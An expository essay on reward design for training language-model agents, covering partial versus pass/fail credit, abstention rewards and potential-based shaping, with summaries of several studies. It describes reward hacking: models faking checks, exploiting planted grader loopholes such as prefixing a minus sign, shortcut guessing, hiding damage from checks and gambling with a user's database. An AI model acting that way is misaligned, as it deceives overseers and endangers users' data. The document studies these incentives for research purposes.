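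This argument assumes that the mediocre and best answers have nothing in common, but in practice a program that passes six tests may share most of its code with one that passes ten. Shang and colleagues prove that if the two answers are similar in the features the model uses, attraction to the mediocre one need not keep the policy from reaching the best. If their features point in opposing directions, the delay gets worse and may be permanent. They also prove a result that favours partial credit. When the two answers are similar enough, giving the mediocre one the lowest reward can keep the policy from ever reaching the best, because training that suppresses the mediocre answer also holds back the best one. The case for partial credit therefore depends partly on whether passing six tests is a step towards passing ten.

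### One constraint or two

To test the idea on a language model, Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on ordinary prompts with two constraints added to each, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other was a pass/fail reward for satisfying both. They trained with GRPO, using 96 responses per prompt.

When the model began with a much higher chance of satisfying one constraint than the other, partial credit could teach it only the easier one, while the pass/fail reward could teach it both. When the model was about equally likely to satisfy either constraint at the start, both rewards tended to work well. Experiments with two other small models, from the Llama and OLMo families, gave similar results.

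The pass/fail reward was less dependable than this suggests. In the unequal case, the model learned both constraints in roughly half the runs and neither in the rest. If a model reliably learns one constraint under partial credit, and is equally likely to learn two or none under pass/fail, it learns one on average either way, so choosing pass/fail is close to a fair gamble for the trainer. But the trainer can repeat a failed run and keep the one that works, while an agent that has gambled with a user's files often can't try again.

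Unequal starting chances don't always cause settling either. Shang and colleagues found that partial credit quickly taught both constraints in some other pairs, even though one had started out far more likely to be satisfied than the other. The pass/fail reward also taught both constraints in some of those pairs but failed in others, often because the model almost never satisfied both at the start. In such cases partial credit gives the model something to learn from, and a trainer can switch to pass/fail later.

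### Credit per test in coding models

*SecureCodeRL* (2026), a method for training models to write secure code, gives partial credit when scoring whether a program works. A program earns 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. These steps are meant to distinguish the many failed programs that crash or print nothing from code that is closer to working.

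A program that prints only "0" earns at least 0.6 on this scale, three times what it earned in the Lua experiment. The earlier honest attempt passes every test 10% of the time, runs but gives wrong output 40% of the time, and crashes 50% of the time. If its failures pass no tests, its expected reward is only 0.44, even if it earns 0.2 for valid syntax whenever it crashes. To beat printing "0", such an attempt must be more likely to pass every test than to crash.

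The staircase also discourages gambling, for the same reason. The sure plan earns 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. A gamble that passes all ten checks with probability 0.6 and otherwise crashes earns 0.68, although both plans pass six checks on average. The staircase gives so much reward for the first signs of a working solution that it discourages attempts that risk losing that reward, including ambitious ones as well as reckless ones.

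Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared the simpler rule, a reward equal to the share of tests passed, with a pass/fail reward. They trained three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters on programming problems, changing only the reward between the runs they compared. They trained all three with GRPO, and one of them also with RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

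Credit per test sped up early learning for one model under GRPO, but it never gave a clear advantage by the end of training. Qwen3-4B solved 44.2% of test problems in a single attempt after training on the share of tests passed and 46.4% after pass/fail training. In the other three comparisons, the difference was at most 0.3 points. When models had sixteen attempts at each problem and needed only one to succeed, those trained with credit per test scored 1.7 to 2.3 points lower than those trained on pass/fail in all four comparisons.

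Settling would produce that pattern, since a policy that favors dependable partial solutions should make fewer of the attempts that occasionally solve a hard problem. But the effect was small. For one model, only 97 of 3,521 training problems (about 3%) were solved under one reward but not the other.

Li and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that the share of tests passed is a poor guide to how close a program is to being correct. A crude brute-force program can pass most tests, while a nearly correct one with a small bug can fail most of them. The updates from partial solutions within a group of attempts then point in different directions and tend to cancel out. The problem was not a shortage of feedback, since 77.5% of the groups whose rewards differed at all contained at least three different scores.

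They also tested a version that gives more weight to difficult tests, an idea taken from Xiaomi's MiMo model. It solved 40.4% of problems in one attempt, no better than the 40.6% for pass/fail. In theory, extra weight on hard tests should counter settling, but it also brings back the reason to gamble. Suppose six of the ten checks are easy and count once each, while the other four are hard and count three times each. The sure plan, which passes the six easy checks, now earns 6/18, or 0.33. The redesign described earlier earns about 0.43 if its failures pass one easy check, so it is again worth trying. But the fair gamble, which passes either everything or two easy checks, earns the most, about 0.56.

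### Pass/fail rewards are gamed too

An agent that gets no credit for unfinished work has no reason to settle for passing only the easy checks, but it can still fake a full pass. How easy the checks are to game determines whether a pass/fail reward makes faking more or less attractive.

Suppose an agent has passed six checks honestly and tries to fake the other four, each with an independent chance *f* of success. Under partial credit, this adds 0.4*f* to its expected reward. Under the pass/fail reward, all four fakes must succeed, so it adds *f*⁴. If each fake works half the time, the gain is 0.2 under partial credit and about 0.06 under pass/fail. If each works 90% of the time, the gain is 0.36 under partial credit and about 0.66 under pass/fail. The two gains are equal when *f* is about 0.74, so a pass/fail reward offers some protection when checks are hard to fake but rewards faking more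 than partial credit does when they are easy.

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on pass/fail rewards with deliberate loopholes. In one mathematics task, the grader accepted either the correct answer or any negative number. A model working on a counting problem reached 115,200 and put a minus sign in front. In another task, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number, and the model learned to copy it. In a programming task, any solution containing the word "else" passed, and the smallest model stopped writing out its reasoning.

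Wang and colleagues kept training each model until it earned more reward than a counterpart trained without the loophole. Their results show that models can learn to fake under a pass/fail reward, but not how often this happens in ordinary training, because they planted the loopholes themselves.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined how eleven models already in use reached their answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. They counted an answer as a shortcut if the model used guessing, search or recall to skip the step that the problem was meant to test. One problem asked for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. A model estimated that the primes lay near 200,162 and tried nearby numbers until a sequence fitted.

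Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview relied on shortcuts least often, for 8.2% of the answers that final-answer grading marked correct. GPT-4.1, an older and weaker model, relied on them most often, for 44.1%. Shortcuts were also more common on harder problems, making up 2.2% of all solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

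A panel of language models identified the shortcuts, and its judgments matched those of human experts on about 75% of 300 test solutions. Ren and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the panel missed more shortcuts than it wrongly flagged. But that sample contained an unusually large share of suspected shortcuts, so the balance of errors could be different elsewhere. Some of the shortcuts count as gaming only if the purpose is to test or teach reasoning, and not if a user simply wants the six primes.

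Many of the shortcuts were gambles. One model wrote, "I will bet on a small solution I missed", before proposing an answer. Ren and colleagues told three leading models to derive their answers properly or decline. The strictest wording of this instruction reduced shortcuts from 22.3% of solutions to 6.9%, but the models declined 22.5% of the problems and their accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost correct answers had come from shortcuts.

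These results concern grading, and they don't establish that pass/fail training caused the behaviour. Ren and colleagues conjecture that it did. They reason that guessing and checking always beats giving up when only the final answer counts, and they propose a controlled training experiment to test the conjecture. However, shortcuts became less common with each new version of GPT and Gemini that they tested, and also across three versions of Claude Opus before rising in the fourth. If pass/fail training encourages shortcuts, other changes between versions may have outweighed its effect.

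## Harm below zero and credit for stopping

Partial credit removes the jump in reward at the pass mark but keeps the minimum reward at 0, so an agent that passes no checks earns the same whether it submitted an empty file or wrecked the user's system.

Suppose the gamble in the ten-check task becomes slightly better on average but also dangerous. It begins with a step that has a 1% chance of destroying the user's database, in which case no checks pass. If the database survives, the plan passes all ten checks with probability 0.51 and two with probability 0.49. Under linear partial credit, its expected reward is

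0.99 × (0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 0.2) ≈ 0.602

The sure plan earns 0.6, so the agent gambles. It would make the same choice whether the database held an afternoon's test data or a hospital's only patient records, because the expected reward doesn't include the database's value.

Reversing the choice requires a negative reward for destroying the database. A penalty of *P* lowers the gamble's expected reward by 0.01*P*. With partial credit, the sure plan has the higher expected reward once *P* exceeds about 0.19. Under the pass/fail reward, *P* has to exceed about 50.5, because the gamble's expected reward is 0.505 and the sure plan's is zero. The penalty can be much smaller with partial credit because partial credit already removes almost all of the gamble's lead.

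In general, the penalty must exceed the gamble's lead in expected reward divided by the chance that the damage happens and someone detects it. The table gives the break-even penalty for a few variations.

| Gamble | Linear credit | Pass/fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of damage, otherwise 51% chance of a full pass | 0.19 | 50.5 |
| Same, but only half of the damage detected | 0.38 | 101 |
| Same, but a 0.1% chance of damage | 7.4 | 509 |
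| Same as the first, but a 60% chance of a full pass | 7.3 | 59.4 |

The figure of 0.19 is low because the gamble is barely better than the sure plan. If the damage were rarer, or the gamble passed noticeably more checks on average, even partial credit would need a much larger penalty.

A trainer who can estimate how harmful the damage is should set the penalty to match, because the break-even penalty protects the database only against this gamble. With a penalty of 0.2, the agent would still accept a 1% risk of damaging the database to pass an extra thirtieth of a check on average.

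A penalty also requires a check that can tell a destroyed database from an empty submission. The agent then has a reason to hide damage from the check, and the larger the penalty, the more it gains by doing so. Partial credit allows smaller penalties, so it also makes concealment less rewarding.

### Limited liability and rare disasters

*Risking Other People's Money* (DeMarzo, Livdan and Tchistyi, 2013) studies the same problem in managers' pay. In its model, a manager can raise short-term profits by exposing the firm to a rare disaster, for instance by selling insurance against a financial crash. Until a crash comes, the premiums look like the result of good management. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, a paper on fund managers, treats taking hidden risks of this kind as a way to fake skill.

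In the simplest version of the model, a project either succeeds or yields nothing. Gambling raises the chance of success by *ρ* but adds a chance *δ* of a disaster, which costs the investors so much that the gamble loses money on average. The contract has to pay the manager an extra *λ* for success, or he would shirk or divert the firm's money. After a disaster he gets nothing, which is the lowest pay a contract can set.

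Let *w*₀ be his pay when the project yields nothing but no disaster occurs. Gambling gains him *ρλ* on average and loses him *δw*₀, so he avoids it only if

*w*₀ ≥ *λρ*/*δ*

This condition doesn't depend on the size of the disaster, just as the agent's calculation didn't depend on the value of the database. If gambling adds five percentage points to the chance of success and carries a 1% risk of disaster, the manager's pay for achieving nothing has to be five times the bonus for success. If the risk is 0.1%, it has to be fifty times. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that when disasters are rare enough, investors do better by letting the manager gamble, or by abandoning the project, than by paying him this much.

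A trainer doesn't face that expense, because raising the reward for every outcome except disaster has the same effect on an agent's choice as lowering the reward for disaster, and neither costs money. The trainer also chooses whether to give an AI system the kind of floor that the law gives a manager.

Detection is a problem for both. DeMarzo and colleagues point out that a year without an oil spill may only mean that a careless company was lucky, whereas a building that survives an earthquake shows that the builder built it carefully. When investors can observe such a test, the best contract pays a manager a large bonus if a crisis comes and his firm survives it. The bonus is *λρ*/*δ*, but investors pay it so rarely that its average cost is only *ρλ*, and preventing the gamble is then always worthwhile. Investors could pay it with options that gain value when other firms collapse, but these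 would also give the manager a reason to bring down his competitors.

A trainer can trigger a rare failure on purpose. If the risky step destroys the database only when a connection drops at the wrong moment, the trainer can run the agent's plan on a copy of the database and cut the connection at that moment. A flaw that would have shown up once in a hundred runs then shows up every time.

Over many periods, even the best contract doesn't prevent all gambling. The manager builds up a claim to future pay, which he would lose in a disaster, but the contract has to reduce that claim after poor results to keep him working. Once the claim falls below a certain level, he has too little to lose and gambles. In the paper's numerical example, he gambles when his claim is worth less than 40 and receives cash only when it exceeds 56. Survivors' bonuses narrow the range in which he gambles but don't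 eliminate it. A manager with a nearly worthless claim is in the same position as an agent whose sure plan falls short of a pass mark.

An employer may therefore prefer to pay such a person to leave. *Golden parachutes under the threat of accidents* (Possamaï and Rossato, 2024) adds random accidents to a model of a long-term contract in which the agent's effort makes accidents less likely. If the agent is more impatient than the employer, ending the contract is never best when accidents are small, but it can be when they are costly. Possamaï and Rossato could not determine whether paying the agent to leave remains optimal when the employer can't observe effort. Still, the model shows why paying someone to stop can make sense when continuing puts more than their own output at risk.

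### The confidence rule

A trainer can likewise give credit for stopping, whether the agent declines to answer a question or hands back a task. Suppose a right answer earns 1, no answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a number between 0 and 1. An agent that is right with probability *p* gains on average by answering if

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*, so the agent should answer only when its chance of being right is above *t*. A penalty of 1 sets that threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. The pass/fail reward has no penalty, so its threshold is 0.

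In the ten-check task, suppose a full pass earns 1, a failed submission loses 3 and handing the task back earns 0. The sure plan passes only six checks, so submitting its work as finished loses 3. The dangerous gamble passes about half the time, so it loses about 1 on average. The agent scores best by handing the task back, ideally with the six checks passing and a note about the other four.

The rule protects less well against rare disasters. A plan that passes 99% of the time and destroys the database 1% of the time still earns 0.96 on average. Only a penalty above 99 would deter the agent from such a plan, and if that penalty applied to every failure, the agent would refuse any task it was less than 99% sure of finishing. Damage therefore needs a separate, larger penalty than ordinary failure.

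In their 2025 paper on guessing, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the rule in the question. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

A sequel, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows that a penalty for wrong answers is equivalent to credit for not answering. Scoring a right answer 1, no answer *t* and a wrong answer 0 gives the same incentives, so a trainer can discourage guessing without negative scores.

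They also tested whether models follow the rule when told about it. Four models that were then among the best, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered 4,326 factual questions with the scoring stated in each prompt. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Knowing the rule doesn't help a model that overestimates its chance of being right, which is one reason to build the rule into training.

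### Measured abstention and accuracy

Credit for stopping can teach a model to give up on questions it could have answered. An early example is *Learning When Not to Answer* (2019), which trained a system to find answers by following links in a database of facts. When "no answer" earned as much as a right answer, the system learned to give "no answer" every time. The researchers then switched to a positive reward for a right answer, a neutral one for "no answer" and a negative one for a wrong answer.

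*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to language models trained with GRPO. A right answer earned 1, an admission of uncertainty 0 and a wrong answer −1, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. The paper compared this with a binary reward that treated abstaining as a wrong answer. The percentages below are averages over four sets of factual questions, for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents and for Qwen2.5 7B without them.

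| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Llama, two-way reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Llama, three-way reward | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |
| Qwen, untrained | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| Qwen, two-way reward | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen, three-way reward | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

Under the three-way reward, Llama's share of right answers was 7.8 points lower than under the two-way reward, and Qwen's was lower than before training. But wrong answers fell much further. Llama's extra abstentions replaced about one right answer for every four wrong ones, so the answers it withheld had on average about a 20% chance of being right, well below the threshold. Some of them may have had a better chance, but the average doesn't suggest that Llama abstained needlessly.

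Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the other two rewards fixed. The results, again in percentages, are for Llama on CRAG, the question set used in training.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 percentage points and right answers by only 1.1. Raising it again to 0.5 cut wrong answers by 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1, so about 63% of the newly withheld answers would have been right. Wei and colleagues call this excessive abstention, which it is by their measure, where one wrong answer cancels one right answer. But if mistakes are harmful enough that a user needs 75% confidence, the model should withhold an answer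 that has a 63% chance of being right.

The habit of abstaining also didn't spread to mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the model trained with the three-way reward abstained on 2.7% of questions and got 84.6% right, up from 83.0% before training. Another method trained the model to imitate the response "I don't know" on questions it had never answered correctly in 256 tries. That model abstained on 91.3% of the GSM8K problems and got 2.4% right.

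*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used the same reward that had failed in 2019, giving 1 for either a right answer or an open admission of uncertainty. The model, Qwen3-8B, could have earned full reward by never answering, but it mostly abstained where it would otherwise have been wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2% on one set and from 49.4% to 60.9% on another. According to the paper, keeping the right answers and withdrawing the doubtful ones was the easiest way to raise reward while changing the model's behaviour as little as possible. If so, the model kept answering because it already tended to answer before this training, since the reward did not favour a right answer over abstaining.

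### When abstaining takes over

*KARL* (2026), however, reports that training with the same three values as Wei and colleagues can make abstention the dominant response. On hard questions, many groups of attempts contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group, GRPO always favours abstaining, because a reward of 0 is above the group's average. Learning stops once every attempt is an abstention.

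Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, found that GRPO was similarly prone to collapse when negative rewards dominated early training on logic puzzles, half of which had no solution. They stabilised training by adding a known correct solution to every group, which works only when the trainer has one.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how giving up can spread to questions a model can answer. In the paper's theoretical model, training adjusts a number that sets the probability of answering. If answering everything loses reward on average, training lowers this probability, and because questions share the same parameters, it falls for easy questions as well as hard ones.

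Recovery is slow because each update is proportional to σ(1 − σ), where σ is the probability of answering. When σ is one in ten thousand, updates are about 2,500 times smaller than when it is one half. Trainers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model, but the penalty's gradient shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile the average reward rises towards zero as wrong answers disappear, so the training curve shows steady improvement.

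Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using a mix of questions chosen so that answering all of them would lose reward. They tracked 500 questions that the model could answer. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008, although it still got 94% to 97% right when forced to answer. When they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, then recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

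The collapse happens only if answering the mix of training questions loses reward overall. Che and colleagues suggest that Wei and colleagues' training data didn't meet this condition. This fits the results on CRAG with retrieved documents, where the Llama model already gave more right answers than wrong ones before training.

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation also cancels out the size of the penalty. If only one attempt in a group of eight answers, its advantage is +√7 if it is right and −√7 if it is wrong, like that of the lone gamble under partial credit. Che and colleagues show that when answers are this rare, every penalty acts like a penalty of 1, so the confidence threshold for answering moves to 50%. A penalty of 4.5, meant to require 82% confidence, would still encourage answers with a 60% chance of being right.

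The same arithmetic can make the penalty for destroying the database ineffective. Suppose seven attempts follow the sure plan and one takes the dangerous gamble. Under the pass/fail reward, the gamble has a 50.5% chance of an advantage of +√7 and a 1% chance of −√7. When it passes two checks, all eight rewards are 0, so every advantage is 0. The gamble's average advantage is about 1.3, whether the penalty is 50 or 50 million. Under partial credit the average falls to about 0.03, but it stays positive however large the penalty is. For the size of a penalty to matter, the trainer has to stop dividing by the group's standard deviation.

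Dropping the division doesn't prevent abstention from taking over, since this happened in Che and colleagues' full training runs, which didn't use the division. Their remedy is to make the model answer every question in training and report its confidence, *c*, between 0 and 1. After training, a confidence threshold determines which answers to show the user. The reward for confidence is 1 − (*Y* − *c*)², where *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true chance of being right.

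With that reward alone, a model could earn the full 1 by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence. Che and colleagues therefore add a separate reward for being right, which has to be larger than 1 to rule this out at every level of confidence. With that reward set at 2, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it was confident enough to answer from 47% to about 80%. The confidence figure came from a separate component that read the model's internal state, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would state its confidence accurately in words.

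For an agent, the method needs a test environment where finishing a bad plan does no harm. It also leaves the incentive to gamble during training, because the reward for being right is still pass/fail. In the ten-check task, an agent would earn 1 by choosing the sure plan and correctly reporting that it will fail, but about 1.76 by choosing the dangerous gamble. The protection comes from the threshold at deployment, which stops an agent that is about 50% confident in its plan when the user requires 75%.

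## Shaped intermediate rewards

The rewards and penalties discussed so far are given once, when the agent has finished, which makes it hard to tell which actions earned them. *PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. An agent told to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet opens the cabinet, then wanders off to a countertop and fails. In another attempt, it tries to walk to the same closed cabinet when it is already there, and also fails. If training uses only the outcome, it penalizes opening the cabinet about as much as the pointless attempt to walk to it.

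Designers therefore often add dense rewards, which the agent receives for apparent progress during the task. These can speed up learning, but they also let the agent earn reward without succeeding.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning reward whenever it headed towards the goal and losing none when it headed away.

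Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem with a short path in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The agent loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. A step forward then earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent gains a point each time it goes forward and back. With no time limit, it does better by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal.

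The same thing can happen with the ten checks. Suppose the agent earns 0.1 whenever a failing check starts to pass and loses nothing when a check breaks. It can then earn as much by breaking and repairing one check ten times as by passing all ten.

Rewarding each check only the first time it passes would stop the repetition, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that one-time bonuses can still change which course of action gets the most reward. An agent could write ten crude programs, each passing a different check, and collect every bonus without writing a program that passes more than one.

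Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested a bonus like the bicycle's in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. Their agent had to cross a small grid to a goal, and it earned a bonus for moving closer but lost nothing for moving away. None of the 20 agents trained this way learned the task. They calculated that stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells could earn about as much as reaching the goal.

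### Paying for changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the added reward and proposed an alternative, potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. When the agent moves from *s* to *s*′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

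*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over three steps, from *s*₀ to *s*₃, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)]

The potentials of the two intermediate states cancel, leaving γ³Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₀). Likewise, a run of *T* steps leaves γ^*T* Φ(*s*_*T*) − Φ(*s*₀). Without discounting, a loop that returns to its starting state adds zero shaping reward, so the agent no longer gains by riding in circles.

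The agent's actions do not affect the starting potential Φ(*s*₀). If the potential at the end is zero, shaping adds −Φ(*s*₀) to every run from that start. The best policy therefore stays the best, and the gap in expected reward between any two policies does not change.

Ng and colleagues' theorem also covers tasks that never end. The proof that Klassen presents starts from the Bellman equation, which defines the value *Q*(*s*, *a*) of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards:

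*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*R* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here E is the average over possible next states, *R* is the ordinary reward, and the maximum is over the next action *a*′. Subtracting Φ(*s*) from both sides, and both adding and subtracting γΦ(*s*′) on the right, gives

*Q*(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*) = E[*R* + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) + γ max (*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − Φ(*s*′))]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with *Q* − Φ in place of *Q*. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same Φ(*s*), so the best action stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of shaping can guarantee this if the designer doesn't know how the environment behaves or what it rewards.

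### The gamble keeps its lead

If gambling is the best policy under a pass/fail reward, it remains the best when potential-based shaping is added. Suppose the potential is the share of checks currently passing, there is no discounting, and no checks pass at the start. The sure plan gains 0.6 in shaping rewards as its six checks begin to pass, then loses 0.6 when the agent submits its work and the potential drops to zero. A successful gamble gains 1 and loses it on submission, but also receives the pass/fail reward of 1. A failed gamble gains 0.2 and loses it on submission.

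The table compares this with two rewards that let the agent keep what it earned along the way.

| Reward | Sure plan | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Gamble's average | Gamble's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pass/fail plus shaping, final potential zero | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pass/fail plus shaping, final potential kept | 0.6 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
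| Shaping alone, final potential kept | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |

Keeping the final potential turns the shaping into partial credit and the pass/fail reward into a completion bonus, which preserves the gamble's advantage. Only the last reward removes that advantage, because it drops the pass/fail reward altogether.

The repayment protects against some kinds of gaming. In the Lua experiment described earlier, programs that merely ran earned 0.2, and models learned to print "0". Under potential-based shaping, an agent would lose that 0.2 on submission. An agent that faked all ten checks would still gain, because it would receive the pass/fail reward.

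The repayment also cancels penalties. Suppose a trainer gives a potential of −50 to any state in which the agent has destroyed the database. The agent loses 50 points when it destroys the database and gets them back when the run ends. The trainer has to put the penalty in the task reward to deter the damage.

Shaping that satisfies the theorem therefore adds no new way to earn reward without doing the task, but for the same reason it leaves in place the incentive to gamble that the pass mark creates. To remove the threshold, a trainer has to change what the agent is rewarded for, so the theorem no longer applies and the agent can again gain by faking checks or settling for the easy ones.

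### The potential at the end of a run

The requirement that the final potential be zero is easy to miss. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows the problem with an example in which an agent can finish in either of two states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. The shaped reward is 100 + 10γ for entering the first state and 1,000γ for entering the second, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

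Grześ had earlier suggested setting the last shaping reward to zero, rather than the last potential, but found that this doesn't solve the problem. With the ten checks, submission would deduct nothing, so the agent would keep its 0.6.

The rule also applies to runs that a time limit cuts off. Suppose the trainer sets the potential to zero when the agent submits but not when time runs out. An agent with six checks passing would then earn nothing by submitting and 0.6 by waiting until time runs out. Khabibullaev and Dandekar left the potential in place at their time limit, but discounting had shrunk its effect to about 4% by then. Without discounting, as in the tool-use study by Kumar and colleagues, the agent would keep the full amount.

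The shaping formula must also use the same discount factor as the rest of the reward, or the potentials will not cancel. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states this condition for step rewards given to language-model agents.

Sources differ on whether the guarantee holds if the potential changes during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a proof that it does, while *Length Value Model* (2026) cautions that the guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the policy. Both may be right, depending on when the change happens. The terms in the sum cancel if the potential changes only between runs. If it changes during a run, they cancel only if each state keeps the value it had when the agent reached it.

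### How shaping changes learning

Shaping can still affect how an agent learns, but only if the training algorithm scores steps separately. In the earlier examples, GRPO compared only whole attempts at the same prompt. These attempts all start from the same state, so without discounting, shaping adds the same −Φ(*s*₀) to each. Subtracting the group's average removes this term, so training proceeds as it would without shaping.

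Shaping also wouldn't make any difference in the simplified model that Shang and colleagues used to study stalling, because it only adds a constant to the expected reward, which doesn't change the gradient.

Algorithms that do judge individual steps usually rely on estimates of how much reward each state will lead to. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that, for several such algorithms, shaping has the same effect as setting the initial estimates to the potential. The learner therefore starts with useful estimates if the potential is good, but has to correct errors if it is poor.

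The share of checks passed is a poor potential under a pass/fail reward. It assigns 0.6 to a program that passes six of ten checks, even though submitting that program earns nothing. If the gamble is a rewrite that starts by deleting the program, its first step appears to lose 0.6. The agent will avoid the rewrite until it learns that passing six checks earns nothing and that the rewrite sometimes passes. If training stops before then, the agent will stick to the sure plan, but more training would bring the gamble back.

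Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments show that the choice of potential matters. They trained agents that could see only a small area around them, using potentials based on distance to the goal. On a grid crossed by a line of lava with a single gap, agents learned faster when the potential used the shortest walkable path. A potential based on straight-line distance, which ignores obstacles, gave no clear improvement over training without shaping.

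The straight-line potential also more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training. The potential was −1 at the start and rose towards zero as the agent approached the goal. Falling into lava ended the run, so the potential there also had to be zero. About halfway along the path, a step into the lava therefore earned about 0.5 immediately, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole run, the shaping rewards added up to the same total whether the agent died or reached the goal, so dying was never the best policy. But an agent that had not yet found the goal had little besides the shaping rewards to learn from.

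A similar problem would arise in the ten-check example if the trainer used minus the share of checks still failing as the potential. With six checks passing, the potential would be −0.4. Crashing the test environment and ending the run would immediately earn 0.4, while fixing another check would earn only 0.1. Using the share of checks passing instead would remove this reward for crashing, but the final step of a fully successful run would then earn nothing, because subtracting the potential of 1 would cancel the pass/fail reward of 1.

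The shortest-path potential also failed in some cases. On a grid with a wall instead of lava, some agents with the narrower field of view got stuck in loops and never learned the task. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected a side effect of discounting, which gives a small reward at every step while the potential is negative, even when the agent stands still. They shifted the potential to turn that reward into a penalty, but agents still got stuck in loops.

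### Step rewards for language-model agents

Many recent methods for training language-model agents reward the change in some measure of progress, but they don't always meet the theorem's conditions. *Look Back to Reason Forward* (2025) has an agent take notes as it reads long texts and rewards it when the notes capture more of the critical information. *IG-Search* (2026) rewards each search query for the information it adds, so the model can learn even when every attempt at a question fails. Across seven question sets, its 3-billion-parameter model answered 43.0% correctly, 1.6 percentage points more than the best method that rewarded only whole attempts.

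*ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to inspect images with tools, record what they found and use it later. A program tracked which subgoals the agent had achieved with valid evidence. After each action, the agent received a reward equal to the change in the share of subgoals achieved, minus a penalty for any error. A subgoal counted only once the agent had achieved everything it depended on, and losing and regaining a subgoal gave no net reward.

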